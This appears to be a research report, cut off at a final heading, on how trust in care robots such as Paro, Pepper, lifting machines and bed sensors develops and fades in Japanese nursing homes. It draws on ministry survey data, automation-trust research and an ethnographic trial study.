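# Care robots in Japanese nursing homes and how trust in them changes over the years

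## What is a care robot, and what does it mean to trust one the right amount?

Care robots are machines that take over part of a carer's work or keep an old or disabled person company. They range from machines that lift residents out of bed to a furry robotic seal that moves when someone strokes it. Japan has promoted them in its nursing homes since the early 2010s, with public money for both the companies that develop them and the homes that buy them. Some homes still use the robots they bought years ago, and others have put them in a storeroom. Staff may have put a robot away because they stopped trusting it, but people also stop using machines they still trust, and they sometimes go on using a machine that they trust more than they should.

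### The homes and their staff

Japan has had public long-term care insurance since April 2000. Everyone aged 40 or over pays premiums, and taxes cover about half the cost. Municipalities run the scheme, assess each applicant and assign one of seven grades of need. The person pays 10% of the price of care, or 20% or 30% if their income is higher, and the insurance pays the rest.

Several kinds of home depend on this insurance. Welfare facilities, which most Japanese know as special nursing homes, care for people with heavy needs, often until they die. Health facilities rehabilitate people who have left hospital and are, in principle, going home. Group homes for people with dementia house up to nine residents per unit. Specified facilities are mostly private homes with their own care staff. The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare (MHLW) oversees them all. According to MHLW's latest survey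 of care technology, *介護現場における生産性の向上等を通じた働きやすい職場環境づくりに資する調査研究事業* (2026), 8,572 welfare facilities, 4,132 health facilities, 14,314 group homes and 6,090 specified facilities claimed insurance payments between April and September 2025.

The official case for robots is a shortage of staff. According to MHLW's *介護テクノロジーに係る施策の動向について* (2026), a set of policy slides, Japan had about 2.15 million care workers in fiscal 2022 and will need about 2.4 million in fiscal 2026 and 2.72 million in fiscal 2040. Prefectures projected those needs from the volume of services municipalities had planned, so the projections cover only the demand for workers. The ministry also expects the supply of potential workers to shrink, with the population aged 15 to 64 falling from 75 million in 2020 to 62 million in 2040.

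Staffing rules link the shortage of workers to the use of care technology. A specified facility must employ at least one care worker or nurse for every three residents. The average home employs more, with one worker to 2.6 residents in specified facilities and one to 2.0 in welfare facilities, but these ratios count all staff, not just those on shift, and at night one person may look after twenty residents. Since 2024 MHLW has allowed a specified facility to go down to 0.9 workers per three residents. To qualify, the home must use several kinds of care technology, try the arrangement for at least three months at normal staffing, and show with data that it has maintained the quality of care and reduced the burden on staff. It must also check its devices regularly for faults. Few homes have taken this up, and MHLW had eight reports under the relaxed rule for fiscal 2024. Still, a home that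 does so relies on its devices to make up for lower staffing, and has fewer workers to step in when a sensor fails.

### Which machines count

MHLW shares the policy with the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which leads on development while MHLW arranges for homes to test the prototypes. Since 2012 the two ministries have kept a list of priority fields, which they revised in 2014, in 2017 and in June 2024. In the 2024 revision, according to MHLW and METI's *ロボット技術の介護利用における重点分野の改訂について* (2024), they changed "robot technology" in the list's title to "care technology" and asked for devices that meet real needs in care homes. The revision added three fields, bringing the total to nine, and MHLW (2024) set April 2025 as the start of the new list.

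| Priority field | Devices it covers |
|---|---|
| Transfer support | Powered suits that a carer wears; free-standing lifting machines |
| Mobility support | Walking aids for outdoors and indoors; worn walking aids |
| Toileting support | Sensors that predict or detect the need; adjustable toilets; help with clothing and movement |
| Monitoring and communication | Sensors for care facilities; sensors for private homes; devices that help people communicate |
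| Bathing support | Devices that help with bathing |
| Care-work support | Systems that collect care records and put them to use |
| Functional training support (new) | Devices and systems for assessing, planning and carrying out exercises |
| Eating and nutrition support (new) | Devices and systems for managing meals and diet |
| Dementia support (new) | Devices and systems for daily life and individual care with dementia |

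Some of these entries are robots only in a loose sense. Kumamoto Prefecture's *介護ロボットとは*, a one-page official explanation, defines a robot as an intelligent machine that senses, judges and moves, but gives a monitoring sensor as an example, even though a sensor under a mattress doesn't move anything. In practice, "care robot" in Japan means any device that policy counts as care technology and that senses, computes or moves under power. A social robot is a care robot made for people to talk to, touch or treat as company. Social robots belong to the same field as bed sensors, but MHLW counts them separately in its surveys, as communication devices.

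This report uses four machines as examples. Paro is a robot in the shape of a baby seal that responds to touch and voice, and homes use it mainly to calm and engage people with dementia. Pepper is a humanoid robot about 120 centimetres tall that talks, gestures and leads groups in songs, quizzes and exercises. The Japanese company SoftBank put it on sale in 2015. Some lifting robots carry some or all of a resident's weight between bed, wheelchair and toilet, while carers wear others to support their backs during the lift. A bed sensor, often a pad under the mattress, detects movement, breathing or pulse and alerts staff when the resident wakes, sits up or leaves the bed. In MHLW's survey, a lifting aid cost a home about 570,000 yen on average, a communication device 390,000 and a monitoring sensor 250,000.

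### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act

Much of the vocabulary for judging how people use such machines comes from research on pilots and plant operators. In 1997, the human factors researchers Parasuraman and Riley distinguished between use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. Use is voluntarily switching automation on or off. Misuse is relying on a machine more than its performance warrants and failing to notice when it goes wrong. Disuse is neglecting a machine that could help, and false alarms commonly cause it. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a task without regard for the effect on the people doing it, which Parasuraman and Riley argued can lead to both misuse and disuse. Abuse is relevant to care homes because the person who chooses a robot often isn't the one who operates it. In MHLW's survey, managers had proposed the purchase in 51% of homes that used monitoring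 sensors, and care workers had proposed it in 34%, with more than one answer possible. A manager's decision to buy a robot isn't abuse in itself, but it can bring a robot into a home before any care worker has asked for it.

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as the "attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is a behaviour, the last step in a chain that runs from belief to attitude to intention to action. For example, a night worker believes that the bed sensor rarely misses anything, feels comfortable leaving the corridor to it, decides to skip the two o'clock round, and skips it. The chain can break at any point, because workload, perceived risk, confidence in one's own skill and the effort of engaging the machine also affect the decision. Even a person who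 trusts the machine and means to use it may run out of time. Lee and See therefore object to defining trust as a kind of behaviour, because this mixes the effect of trust with everything else that governs what people do.

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the machine's abilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. Their example of overtrust is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because the crew did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned. They illustrate distrust with paper mills where operators rejected automatic controllers. They also consider how specific a person's trust is. A lifting robot may work well with a light resident who can follow instructions and badly with a heavy one who is frightened. A carer who trusts the robot equally with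 both will trust it too much with the heavy resident and too little with the light one, even if that level of trust is right on average.

Trust and reliance also affect each other. If nobody trusts a machine, nobody uses it, so nobody gets a reason to change their mind. Lee and See point out that this problem is worse for some machines than for others. A carer can ignore a bed sensor's alert, look into the room anyway, and learn whether the alert was right, but can learn what a lifting robot does only by lifting with it. High trust also carries a risk, because people watch a trusted machine less closely and may miss its occasional faults. Lee and See also distinguish acting on an alarm from acting on the absence of one. Carers do both with a bed sensor when they run to the room if it sounds and stay away if it is silent.

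Lee and See warn against applying findings from one culture to another. They cite a survey of 1,136 Japanese and 501 Americans in which the Japanese trusted people in general less than the Americans did and valued personal relationships more. It is unclear how far this extends to machines.

Many philosophers hold that nobody can trust an object. A person can rely on a ladder, they argue, but trusting something means being ready to feel betrayed by it, and a ladder has made no promises. Sweeney (2022), in *Trusting social robots*, replies that people do trust machines such as Paro, because these behave like creatures with intentions. But while friendly behaviour in a human is some evidence of goodwill, in a robot it is evidence only of design. Her solution is that users know this on some level and can switch between treating the robot as a character and treating it as a product. Their trust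 is appropriate as long as a separate judgement of the product's reliability supports it. A resident with advanced dementia may be unable to make that switch, which limits the solution in the setting where Paro is most common. The solution works better for staff, who can talk to Paro as if it were a pet and still count how often it settles a restless resident. Their judgement of its reliability, the expectation that the robot will do what is needed when it matters, is the kind of trust that one can compare with performance.

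### What is special about the first weeks

The novelty effect is the extra interest or benefit a robot produces only because it is new. For example, residents gather round a robot seal they have never seen before, and staff volunteer to try it. The effect is separate from trust, since a person may be curious about a machine without expecting much of it. It is also separate from the help a supplier's trainer gives, although both tend to end at about the same time.

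Early trust in a machine rests on little evidence. In an experiment that Lee and See describe, operators who had read what an automatic system was for began with a high level of faith in it, before they had any record of its performance. People who expect perfection may then stop using a machine when they find that it makes mistakes. Not everyone starts with high trust. Zafrani (2022), in *Between Fear and Trust*, followed 19 older Israelis who lived at home with an exercise robot and found two groups, "Fans" who enjoyed and trusted it and "Skeptics" who did not. The Skeptics had expressed fear of the technology before they began. We can't conclude much about Japanese nursing homes from such a small group, but the finding is a reason to measure trust on the first day instead of assuming that it is high.

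### Two formulas and an invented robot

The first formula measures how far trust is off:

**calibration error = believed success rate − actual success rate**

A positive result means too much trust and a negative one too little. The second formula predicts use. A worker uses the robot when

**believed success rate × benefit > cost in time and effort**

The benefit is what the worker saves when the robot succeeds, compared with doing the job by hand. This calculation counts the worker's time and effort but not the purchase price, which the home has already paid. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, make a similar comparison, predicting use from the difference in reliability between the aid and manual work.

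A hypothetical lifting robot works on 70% of attempts. Each success saves ten minutes' worth of labour and strain, but every attempt takes five minutes to fetch the machine and fit the sling. In week one, staff believe the robot works 90% of the time. By month six, after a few memorable failures, they believe it works only 40% of the time. In the last two rows of the table, staff instead believe the correct rate of 70%.

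| Invented case | Believed success | Calibration error | Expected benefit | Cost | Do staff use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week one | 90% | +20 points | 9 minutes | 5 minutes | Yes |
| Month six | 40% | −30 points | 4 minutes | 5 minutes | No |
| Accurate belief, quick set-up | 70% | 0 | 7 minutes | 5 minutes | Yes |
| Accurate belief, slow set-up | 70% | 0 | 7 minutes | 8 minutes | No |

In month six the robot would still save an average of two minutes per attempt, so leaving it idle is disuse in the strict sense. This disuse is likely to last, because staff who don't use the robot never see the 70%.

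When set-up is slow, staff can use a machine less even as their trust in it becomes better calibrated. Suppose the home moves the machine to a storeroom on another floor, so that fetching and fitting it now takes eight minutes. Staff know exactly how well it works, and they are right to leave it there. If they still believed the 90% figure, they would keep using it and lose an average of a minute each time.

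The formula assumes that a failure wastes only set-up time. This is reasonable for a lifting machine that will not start, but it greatly understates the harm when a bed sensor gives no alert as a resident falls.

Sensible non-use also occurs in the laboratory. Kirlik (1991), in *Acquisition and Production of Skilled Behavior in Dynamic Decision-Making Tasks*, studied five students who each piloted a simulated helicopter while typing commands to four others. The designers expected them to switch on the autopilot whenever they had to type, but none of them used it that way. Switching it on took 5 to 10 seconds and a typing session lasted only 5 to 15, so the set-up took at least a third of the time in which the autopilot could help. The autopilot also flew at no more than 75% of the top manual speed. Kirlik then built a mathematical model to find the best policy and concluded that many of the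 participants may have been acting appropriately. The title of the journal version, Kirlik (1993), *Modeling strategic behavior in human-automation interaction*, includes the phrase "can (and should) go unused" about such an aid. A study of five students in a simulator cannot show how common this is, but it does show that people can have good reasons not to use a technically sound machine.

MHLW reports that when one carer with a lifting aid replaced two carers without one, the time spent moving the resident fell by nine minutes per toilet visit. However good the carer thinks the aid's motor is, that time is lost again if the aid takes ten minutes to fetch and fit.

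A home that stops using a robot has not necessarily lost trust in it. In MHLW's survey, nearly the same share of homes had stopped using their lifting aids (18.7%) as their communication devices (18.8%), but the reasons could be quite different. Staff in one home may find the sling too slow to fit, while residents in another may have tired of the talking robot, even if everyone believes the machines work. Continued use does not prove trust either, since a worker may carry the sensor's receiver because the manager insists and still walk every round. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to ask staff what they expect of the robot, record how often it succeeds, and time the set-up.

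## How many homes adopted care robots, and how many stopped using them?

Nearly half of Japan's residential care services had monitoring sensors in 2025, and fewer than one in fifty owners had stopped using them. Far fewer homes bought lifting aids and communication devices, and nearly one in five buyers had stopped using them. These figures come from the survey that MHLW ran between September and November 2025, and there are good reasons to think the real rates of stopping are higher.

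### What the state paid for

The state pays companies to develop care robots, and pays homes to buy them and, more recently, to keep using them. Actu Alt Plus' *Japon : maisons de retraite, le capteur plutôt que le robot* (2026), an article on a French news site, lists the maximum amounts for development and purchase. Japan's medical research agency, AMED, offers a development project up to 100 million yen a year, and NEDO, a second public funding agency, offers up to 20 million. A home that buys a device can get back up to 300,000 yen from a regional fund, or up to 1 million yen for a lifting or bathing robot, which spares carers heavy physical work. The article lists six priority fields, but there are now nine, so these amounts may date from before the 2024 revision.

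One early national scheme used the supplementary budget for fiscal 2015 (Japan's fiscal years begin in April). When MHLW drew up a mailing list of robot owners in 2019, it counted 2,930 facilities that had acquired robots under this scheme and another 846 that had used the regional fund in fiscal 2017 and 2018. The ministry's current programme to speed up the development and spread of care technology began in fiscal 2016 and has no set end date.

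The best data on what this money bought come from MHLW's fiscal 2018 survey, which 1,845 of 5,029 facilities answered. The 1,262 facilities with care robots had 6,552 devices in total, including 5,648 monitoring sensors. National or local subsidies helped pay for 48% of the devices. The subsidized share varied considerably by type of device, and so did the homes' opinions of them.

| Device, fiscal 2018 | Devices bought with public subsidy | Homes that saw no benefit | Homes that found set-up and clearing away slow |
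|---|---|---|---|
| Powered suits that carers wear | 76% | 44% | 71% |
| Free-standing lifting machines | 61% | 16% | 37% |
| Monitoring sensors | 47% | 7% | 5% |
| Communication devices | 31% | 15% | 11% |

Of these four devices, homes used public money most often for the powered suits, which also had the worst reception. The complaint about set-up probably matters more here than careless buying with subsidies, since a suit that is slow to put on can take up more of a carer's time than it saves. Two thirds of the homes with suits named the subsidy as a reason for getting them, but homes had subsidies for an even larger share of their mobility aids (85%), and only 2 of the 23 homes with such aids saw no benefit.

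About a quarter of the homes with communication devices said they had acquired one to test it, as did 22% of those with powered suits and 10% of those with sensors. Homes obtained 28% of their communication devices with support from research projects. A home that tries a talking robot for a research team and then stops counts as having abandoned it under the definition used here, even though it may never have planned to keep using it.

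In 2018 MHLW also began to reward homes for using sensors. A home with sensors for at least 15% of its residents could claim a night-staffing bonus with 0.1 fewer workers than otherwise required. In the fiscal 2018 survey, only 5.8% of eligible homes with sensors had done so, and most of the others said they had enough night staff without it.

The productivity bonus introduced in the 2024 revision of care fees has been far more popular. In August 2025, according to MHLW, 31.9% of welfare facilities claimed its lower tier and 2.8% its higher tier. The higher tier is demanding. Of the homes on the lower tier, 62% said they found it hard to provide sensors for every resident. A home keeps a purchase subsidy whatever happens to the robot afterwards, but it loses the bonus if it no longer meets the conditions. This gives managers a reason to keep the sensors running whether or not the night staff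 find them useful.

### Sensors spread, and most other devices did not

MHLW sent its 2025 survey to 19,606 facilities and received 6,875 replies, a response rate of 35.1%. It first picked 13,113 facilities, nearly all at random, from 22 kinds of insured care service, including visiting and day services. It then added 6,493 facilities that claimed bonuses linked to technology, to learn how those bonuses were working. It rightly left this second group out when it calculated how many facilities have each device, since including facilities chosen for using technology would have inflated the result.

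Among the 2,565 residential and overnight services that remained, 47.2% had monitoring sensors, compared with 30.0% in fiscal 2022. The next most common physical devices were bathing aids (26.2%) and lifting aids (15.8%), which here include powered suits. Mobility aids (4.4%), communication devices (2.9%) and toileting aids (2.2%) remained rare after more than a decade of official promotion. The typical Japanese nursing home has never had a talking robot to stop using.

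The growth in sensors looks real. The rise from 30.0% to 47.2% requires a little over a third of owners to have bought their first sensor since fiscal 2022, and 63% of owners who gave a date had bought theirs since 2021. MHLW also reports that care-record software rose from 10.2% to 56.4% of residential services in the same three years. That would require about four fifths of owners to have bought their first system since fiscal 2022, but only 46% of those who gave a date had introduced one between 2021 and 2025. Most of the increase in software must therefore come from a change in what MHLW or the homes counted.

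Homes that already had sensors also added more. In the fiscal 2018 survey, two thirds of homes with sensors used them for five residents or fewer. In the next survey, in winter 2019–20, MHLW asked owners how many they had installed at first and how many they had now. The number with ten or more had doubled, from 149 homes to 298, out of 1,226. By 2025 the average owner had 30. That average includes homes from the bonus sample, which have a financial reason to own many, but the doubling by 2019–20 came before the productivity bonus existed. Buying more sensors after using a few is better evidence of a home's opinion of them than ticking "satisfied" on a survey. Even so, only a third of owners in 2025 could monitor every resident individually.

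Price only partly explains this. The median price was 150,000 yen for a sensor, 250,000 for a communication device, 470,000 for a lifting aid and 2.7 million for a bathing aid. But homes buy sensors in large numbers, and the average owner had spent 6.9 million yen on them, about four times what the average owner of lifting aids had spent on those. Managers evidently would pay for a care robot if they thought it worth having, though subsidies reduced the cost. Of the 2,155 facilities that had introduced any care technology since fiscal 2023, 69% had applied for a subsidy, and just over half of the applicants received the full amount they asked for.

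Cost keeps many facilities from adopting any care robots. When MHLW asked the 1,292 facilities that had none of the listed technologies why not, 68% named the purchase price, 49% the running costs and 36% the need to train staff and change how they work. Two thirds of these facilities had never applied for a subsidy. About half of those said there was no device they wanted, and 23% said they did not know enough about the subsidies. Raising the subsidy ceiling would not help facilities that want none of the available devices.

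Estimates of adoption also depend on the wording of the survey. In the autumn of 2025, Fukuoka Prefecture asked its care providers about "care robots", and 28% of the 1,386 that replied had introduced them at least in part. The figure rose to 74% when the prefecture also counted providers with information technology such as software. Only 17% of providers replied, and the replies presumably included visiting services, which have little use for a bed sensor, so the 28% is weak evidence of adoption in nursing homes.

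### Nearly one in five owners gave up lifting aids and communication devices

MHLW asked all facilities that had introduced a device whether they still used it. The table shows their answers next to the adoption rates. The fifth column gives a 95% confidence interval, calculated for this report with the Wilson formula. The interval accounts for chance variation in a sample of that size, but not for any bias in who answered.

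| Device | Residential services that have it | Owners that no longer use it | Share | 95% range | Most common reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication devices | 2.9% | 36 of 191 | 18.8% | 14–25% | Did not bring the expected benefit |
| Lifting aids | 15.8% | 169 of 903 | 18.7% | 16–21% | Did not bring the expected benefit |
| Toileting aids | 2.2% | 20 of 156 | 12.8% | 8–19% | Did not bring the expected benefit |
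| Mobility aids | 4.4% | 31 of 262 | 11.8% | 8–16% | Intended users no longer there |
| Bathing aids | 26.2% | 40 of 1,499 | 2.7% | 2–4% | Intended users no longer there |
| Monitoring sensors | 47.2% | 49 of 2,769 | 1.8% | 1–2% | Intended users no longer there |

The gap between sensors and communication devices is far too large to be chance variation in small numbers. The order among the top four is much less certain, and the difference of a tenth of a percentage point between communication devices and lifting aids is too small to support any conclusion.

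Similar shares of owners stopped using lifting aids and communication devices, but homes have had their lifting aids for longer. The average owner introduced its first lifting aid in 2020 and its first communication device in late 2021. If homes had stopped at a steady rate since then, about 4% of lifting-aid owners would have stopped each year, compared with between 5% and 6% of communication-device owners. These estimates are rough because they use the average date of a home's first device, which may not be the device it stopped using. With only 191 owners of communication devices, the difference could also be due to chance.

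Hardly any homes with bathing aids had stopped using them, even though they had introduced their first one around 2016 on average, long before most of the other devices arrived. Time alone therefore doesn't explain why homes gave up lifting aids and communication devices. A bathing aid does a job that staff have to do anyway, several times a day, and a home is unlikely to leave idle a device that costs 3.3 million yen on average.

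The reasons in the last column differ clearly between devices, but it is hard to infer from them how much staff trusted the devices. Staff may stop using a walking aid because the resident who needed it died or moved out, and still think as well of it as before. "Did not bring the expected benefit" comes closer to a loss of trust. It could mean that staff expected too much and sensibly gave up the robot once they understood what it could do. It could equally mean that they gave up too early on a machine that would have helped, like the staff in the invented month-six case.

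Only 45% of homes with lifting aids and 51% of homes with communication devices told MHLW that they keep track of what the device achieves. Managers without such records are giving an impression, not a measurement, when they report whether a robot brought any benefit.

MHLW also asked owners which of their original aims the device had met. Among owners of lifting aids, 94% had hoped to reduce the strain on staff and 84% felt that this had happened. Among owners of communication devices, 83% had hoped for better care and 67% felt they had got it. Of the 191 communication-device owners, 22 (11.5%) had seen no effect on any aim, compared with 1.2% of sensor owners. MHLW's commentary puts this share below 10% for every device, but its own table shows communication devices as the one exception.

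Staff refusal was the most common reason for stopping only with care-record software and with meal-management systems, and for the meal systems it tied with the departure of the staff who had used them. Only ten facilities had stopped using the software and eight the meal systems. There is therefore little evidence here that homes give up on robots mainly because care workers reject them. However, managers usually fill in such forms, and they may record "no benefit" when care workers would have said they never wanted the technology.

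### Why the true rates are probably higher

The table of current use combines the random sample with facilities that MHLW added because they claim bonuses. MHLW notes that the adoption tables exclude the added group, but it puts no such note on the table of use. The totals confirm that this table includes the group, since it counts 2,769 facilities with sensors and the random sample had only 1,267. More than half of the sensor owners in the table therefore come from the added group, as do about half of the owners of lifting aids (457 of 903) and communication devices (96 of 191).

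Facilities that earn a bonus for using a particular device are less likely than others to have stopped using it. If every facility that had stopped belonged to the random sample and none to the added group, the share that had stopped would be 3.9% for sensors (49 of 1,267) and 38% for both communication devices (36 of 95) and lifting aids (169 of 446). These are upper limits, and the true shares are almost certainly much lower. Even at its upper limit, the share for sensors is far below the shares for the other two devices, but those could be well above one in five without contradicting anything MHLW published.

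Homes that got rid of a robot may also have been left out of the count. MHLW asked about a device's use only if the facility said it had introduced that device. A manager who arrived in 2023, for example, may not know that the home leased a Pepper in 2017 and returned it. Of the 1,292 facilities that reported having no care technology, 85 had at some time applied for a subsidy to buy some. The authorities probably rejected some of these applications, and other facilities may still have been waiting for delivery, but a few may have bought a robot and got rid of it. If another 20 homes had owned a communication device and stopped using it, the rate for those devices would rise from 18.8% to 26.5%.

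Facilities that reported "still using" a device did not all use it daily. Among those still using sensors, 91% used them nearly every day. For lifting and mobility aids, the figure was 82%, but it covers only 126 facilities, even though 720 had said they were still using lifting aids, not counting mobility aids. MHLW doesn't report how often facilities used communication devices. A home that brought out Paro only for visitors could truthfully say it was still using it.

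In a second national survey, published in July 2026, the Care Work Foundation, a public body, asked 8,955 establishments which technologies they used daily as of 1 October 2025. According to Actu Alt Plus, 1.0% of establishments of all kinds used a talking robot every day. In MHLW's random sample, 2.1% of all facilities had a communication device. If four fifths of those still used it, 1.7% of all facilities were using one. On these figures, about four in ten of the facilities still using a communication device do not use it daily.

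The comparison relies on two different samples and on two categories that may not match, so it needs testing on the other devices. It works well for lifting aids, which the foundation found in daily use in 9.1% of residential establishments. MHLW's figures imply about 10%, after excluding owners who have stopped using the aid or use it less than daily. The comparison fails for sensors, because the foundation found daily use of bed sensors in 66.7% of residential establishments, while only 47.2% of MHLW's residential services own any monitoring sensor. Either the foundation reached better-equipped homes, or its respondents counted simple alarm mats that MHLW's respondents left out. The estimate for talking robots is therefore plausible but uncertain.

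The "communication devices" category must also include devices simpler than social robots, such as tablets or voice amplifiers. The average owner had ten devices, and 28 of the 191 owners had sixteen or more, which is more Peppers than an ordinary nursing home would keep. Twenty-four owners paid under 50,000 yen per device, while 41 paid 500,000 or more. The published totals don't show whether homes gave up the simpler devices more or less often than Paro. The 18.8% is the best national figure for social robots, but it covers these other devices too.

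### Earlier surveys and local follow-ups

MHLW's 2019–20 survey provides an independent check on the rate for sensors. The ministry sent it only to facilities already recorded as robot owners, and 1,669 of 3,771 replied. Of the 1,226 that said they had introduced monitoring sensors, 25 (2.0%) had none in place at the time. Most had installed their first sensor two or three years earlier. The 2.0% is very close to the 1.8% found in 2025, and MHLW had not enlarged the earlier sample with bonus claimants. That makes it less likely that the bonus sample badly distorted the 2025 figure for sensors, though a home that had thrown out its only sensor could have answered "not introduced" here too. On the list of robot owners, 406 facilities said they had no monitoring sensor, but many of them will have owned a different kind of robot, so they cannot all be counted as homes that stopped using sensors.

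Prefectures and cities that pay for robots can track them more easily because they know who received what. MHLW and the Techno-Aid Association, a foundation that promotes assistive devices, ask every prefecture each year for the results of its subsidy schemes. Their stated purpose is to learn how far care technology has spread across the country. They can do that by counting new purchases, without checking whether the previous year's robots are still running.

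Shiga Prefecture follows up with the providers it subsidises, asking each whether its robot is in the first, second or third year of use. One reply came from a 60-place welfare facility in Otsu that had bought a monitoring device for every place in February 2023. In the spring of 2024, the prefecture collected answers from 116 providers that had received subsidies in fiscal 2021 to 2023. About 83% felt that the robots had made their work more efficient, and about 98% wanted to introduce more.

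Together, those two percentages mean that at least 15% of the providers wanted more robots without feeling that the ones they had made them more efficient. They may have valued something else, such as less strain on staff, which some of them reported. But they were also answering the office that had paid for their robots and might pay for the next ones, so they had nothing to lose by saying they wanted more. Providers that weren't using their robots had little reason to respond. Shiga's results are therefore good evidence that many recipients were content one to three years after buying their robots, but only weak evidence of how many had stopped using them.

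Okayama City instead lent selected care robots to insured care providers and studied how the robots fared, as described in its March 2023 report. A loan lets staff find out that a robot is too slow or too heavy before the home spends anything, which should reduce the number of robots that end up in storerooms. Loans also affect later survey results. A home that borrows a robot, dislikes it and returns it can truthfully tell MHLW that it never introduced one, while a home that buys the same robot with a subsidy and dislikes it is counted among the owners who stopped using theirs. Where loans are common, the national rate of abandonment should therefore fall even if staff think no better of the robots than before.

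## What do care workers do with a robot after the trial ends?

The anthropologist James Wright spent seven months in a Japanese nursing home, which he calls Sakura, while it tried out three robots: a lifting machine called Hug, the seal Paro and the humanoid Pepper. Sakura returned all three after the trial. MHLW's figures on robot abandonment may leave out homes like this. Wright describes Sakura in several articles and in a book, *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023).

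Sakura is a special nursing home in Kanagawa Prefecture, next to Tokyo. Wright reported in a 2019 article that it had 37 care staff, about half of them temporary or part-time, and 80 residents with an average age of 89. Almost all the residents had some dementia or a serious physical disability, and more than half used wheelchairs. Wright first watched how the staff worked without robots. The trials that followed lasted six weeks, according to Anne Allison's review of *Robots Won't Save Japan*.

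### Staff turned against the lifting machine almost at once

Hug is a heavy, box-shaped machine with an arm. The carer helps the resident lean over the arm and presses a button to raise it. The carer then wheels the machine to the bed, wheelchair or toilet and presses another button to lower the resident.

Of the three robots, Hug had the clearest purpose. Staff at Sakura lifted residents by hand about 400 times a day, and Wright told Danely in *Relatives and Robots* that more than 80% of them reported back pain. (Allison gives 58% for back problems, perhaps from a narrower question.) Promoters of lifting robots expected care workers to be eager to use them.

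The staff objected to Hug almost immediately. In an interview on the Tech Won't Save Us podcast, *Robots Aren't the Solution to Elder Care*, Wright recalled them saying that it looked scary and that residents wouldn't like it. When the staff tried it, a couple of residents found the lift uncomfortable and others said it was fine. The carers took the complaints as a sign that Hug wasn't safe. They also wanted to care with their own hands, and Wright told Danely that one objected to moving old people around "like a piece of luggage".

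Using Hug also took time. Staff couldn't leave it in a corridor or bedroom, because a resident might trip over it or press a button, so they had to fetch it for every lift and put it away afterwards. It was too big for some rooms and hallways. Hundt (2024) points out in *Can 'Robots Won't Save Japan' Save Robotics?*, his review of the book, that staff had to move the robot before they could move the person. Carers and residents used to joke and gossip during lifts, and they had less chance to do so with the robot.

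Most of these objections don't depend on whether Hug's arm worked. A carer could be sure that it would lift a resident every time and still object to fetching it, or to lifting people by machine at all. Many carers at Sakura also didn't use slings, which are simpler. The belief that Hug was unsafe was a judgement of its performance, but the staff formed it after only a few lifts. Once they had rejected the machine, they had little chance to find out whether they were right.

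The staff may also have undervalued Hug because using it takes a few extra minutes now, while the lower risk of back trouble comes years later, perhaps after the carer has left the job.

### Paro needed watching

Paro looked like the easiest of the three to keep. Staff could put it on a table and let residents stroke it, and for the first few days both groups responded well. Then staff began to worry about two residents. A man in a wheelchair found the zip under Paro's fur and tried to take the skin off, so staff moved it to a table he couldn't reach. A woman took Paro to her room on her lap, put it to bed and talked to it, often crying. Eventually she refused to eat or sleep unless Paro was beside her.

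The staff disagreed about what to do. Hundt discusses a resident called Ito, apparently the same woman, and reports that some carers thought Paro was good for her because it stimulated her. Others feared it was making her dementia worse by encouraging her to withdraw into her own world. The staff decided to ration Paro and supervise its use, but this took time they didn't have, and quite often they put it out of reach.

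Paro therefore spent less time with residents, even though it worked as designed and at least one resident wanted more time with it. Anyone who had only logged Paro's hours of use would have seen use surge and then decline, and could easily have blamed fading novelty.

Hundt complains that the book describes Ito's behaviour from the outside and hardly considers her point of view. She may have wanted time alone, or found the common room too noisy. He also suggests that some residents like her could be autistic without a diagnosis, but this is speculation, and he admits it might not fit any particular resident in the book. His complaint still matters for judging the staff's decision, because preferring a robot to the common room may not be a problem, whereas refusing meals is one whatever the reason.

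### Pepper needed a human beside it

The staff enjoyed having Pepper around. They wheeled it to the front of the room, where it played music and demonstrated upper-body exercises. The manager had hoped it would sing the national anthem or local songs, but the trial model didn't let the home choose its songs.

Every day, someone had to explain to the residents what Pepper was. They watched it with interest but mostly didn't do the exercises. Those at the back couldn't see the short robot well or make out its high-pitched voice. So a care worker stood next to Pepper, copied its movements and repeated what it said. Pepper also sometimes broke down, and it needed Wi-Fi, which Sakura barely had.

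Before Pepper came, a care worker led these sessions by talking with the residents. With Pepper, the home still needed that worker, and somebody also had to move, start and troubleshoot the robot. Other homes had similar trouble. A SoftBank manager quoted in the World Economic Forum's *Robots are helping to take care of Japanese senior citizens* (2018) acknowledged that some care workers found Pepper difficult to set up. The columnist in Gulf Today's *AI is coming for our aging parents ready or not* (2026) saw a Pepper lead an exercise class next to a human handler making the same movements.

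The staff at Sakura liked Pepper but did not rely on it to run a session alone. A questionnaire about how much they enjoyed the robot would not have shown this.

### Did the robots save any work?

According to Allison, Sakura's manager concluded that none of the three robots had saved enough of the staff's time. Wright goes further and argues that the robots "displaced rather than replaced human labor". With Hug, carers spent less time holding and talking to residents and more time steering, cleaning and storing a machine. With Pepper, they copied an exercise class instead of leading it. Wright calls this deskilling and adds that it raises the cost of care, because the home has to pay for the robot and still needs the worker. Losing even a few minutes an hour mattered to staff who were already running from one call to the next.

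The engineers who developed these machines seldom saw this extra work. Wright spent three months at the national research institute that administered the government's care-robot project, and knew of only one visit its engineers made to a care home during that time. He says some developers didn't count fetching and storing a robot as work.

Wright's observations are good evidence that the robots created new tasks, but weaker evidence that the robots would have taken more time than they saved in the long run. Staff get faster with practice, and a home that owns a lifting machine can find a better place to keep it. But a robot can also seem better in a trial because it is still new. A six-week trial in one home can't show which effect is larger.

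In a note to the 2019 article, Wright reports interviewing managers and staff at several other homes that had bought care robots, as well as people from robot companies. He found "substantial evidence" that staff and residents had largely stopped using the robots within a few months, but he gives no numbers. This sounds much worse than MHLW's finding that about four fifths of the owners of lifting aids and communication devices still used them in 2025. Both findings could be right if many of those owners use their robots only occasionally, or if homes have become more careful buyers since Wright's interviews.

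Wright's conclusions are about three machines as they were in the late 2010s, and he doesn't claim that all care technology fails. Sakura's staff kept their records on iPads, and the home eventually adopted robot vacuum cleaners because the care workers didn't want to hoover and mop. He also thinks software for predicting falls could be useful.

### Homes that bought their robots had similar trouble

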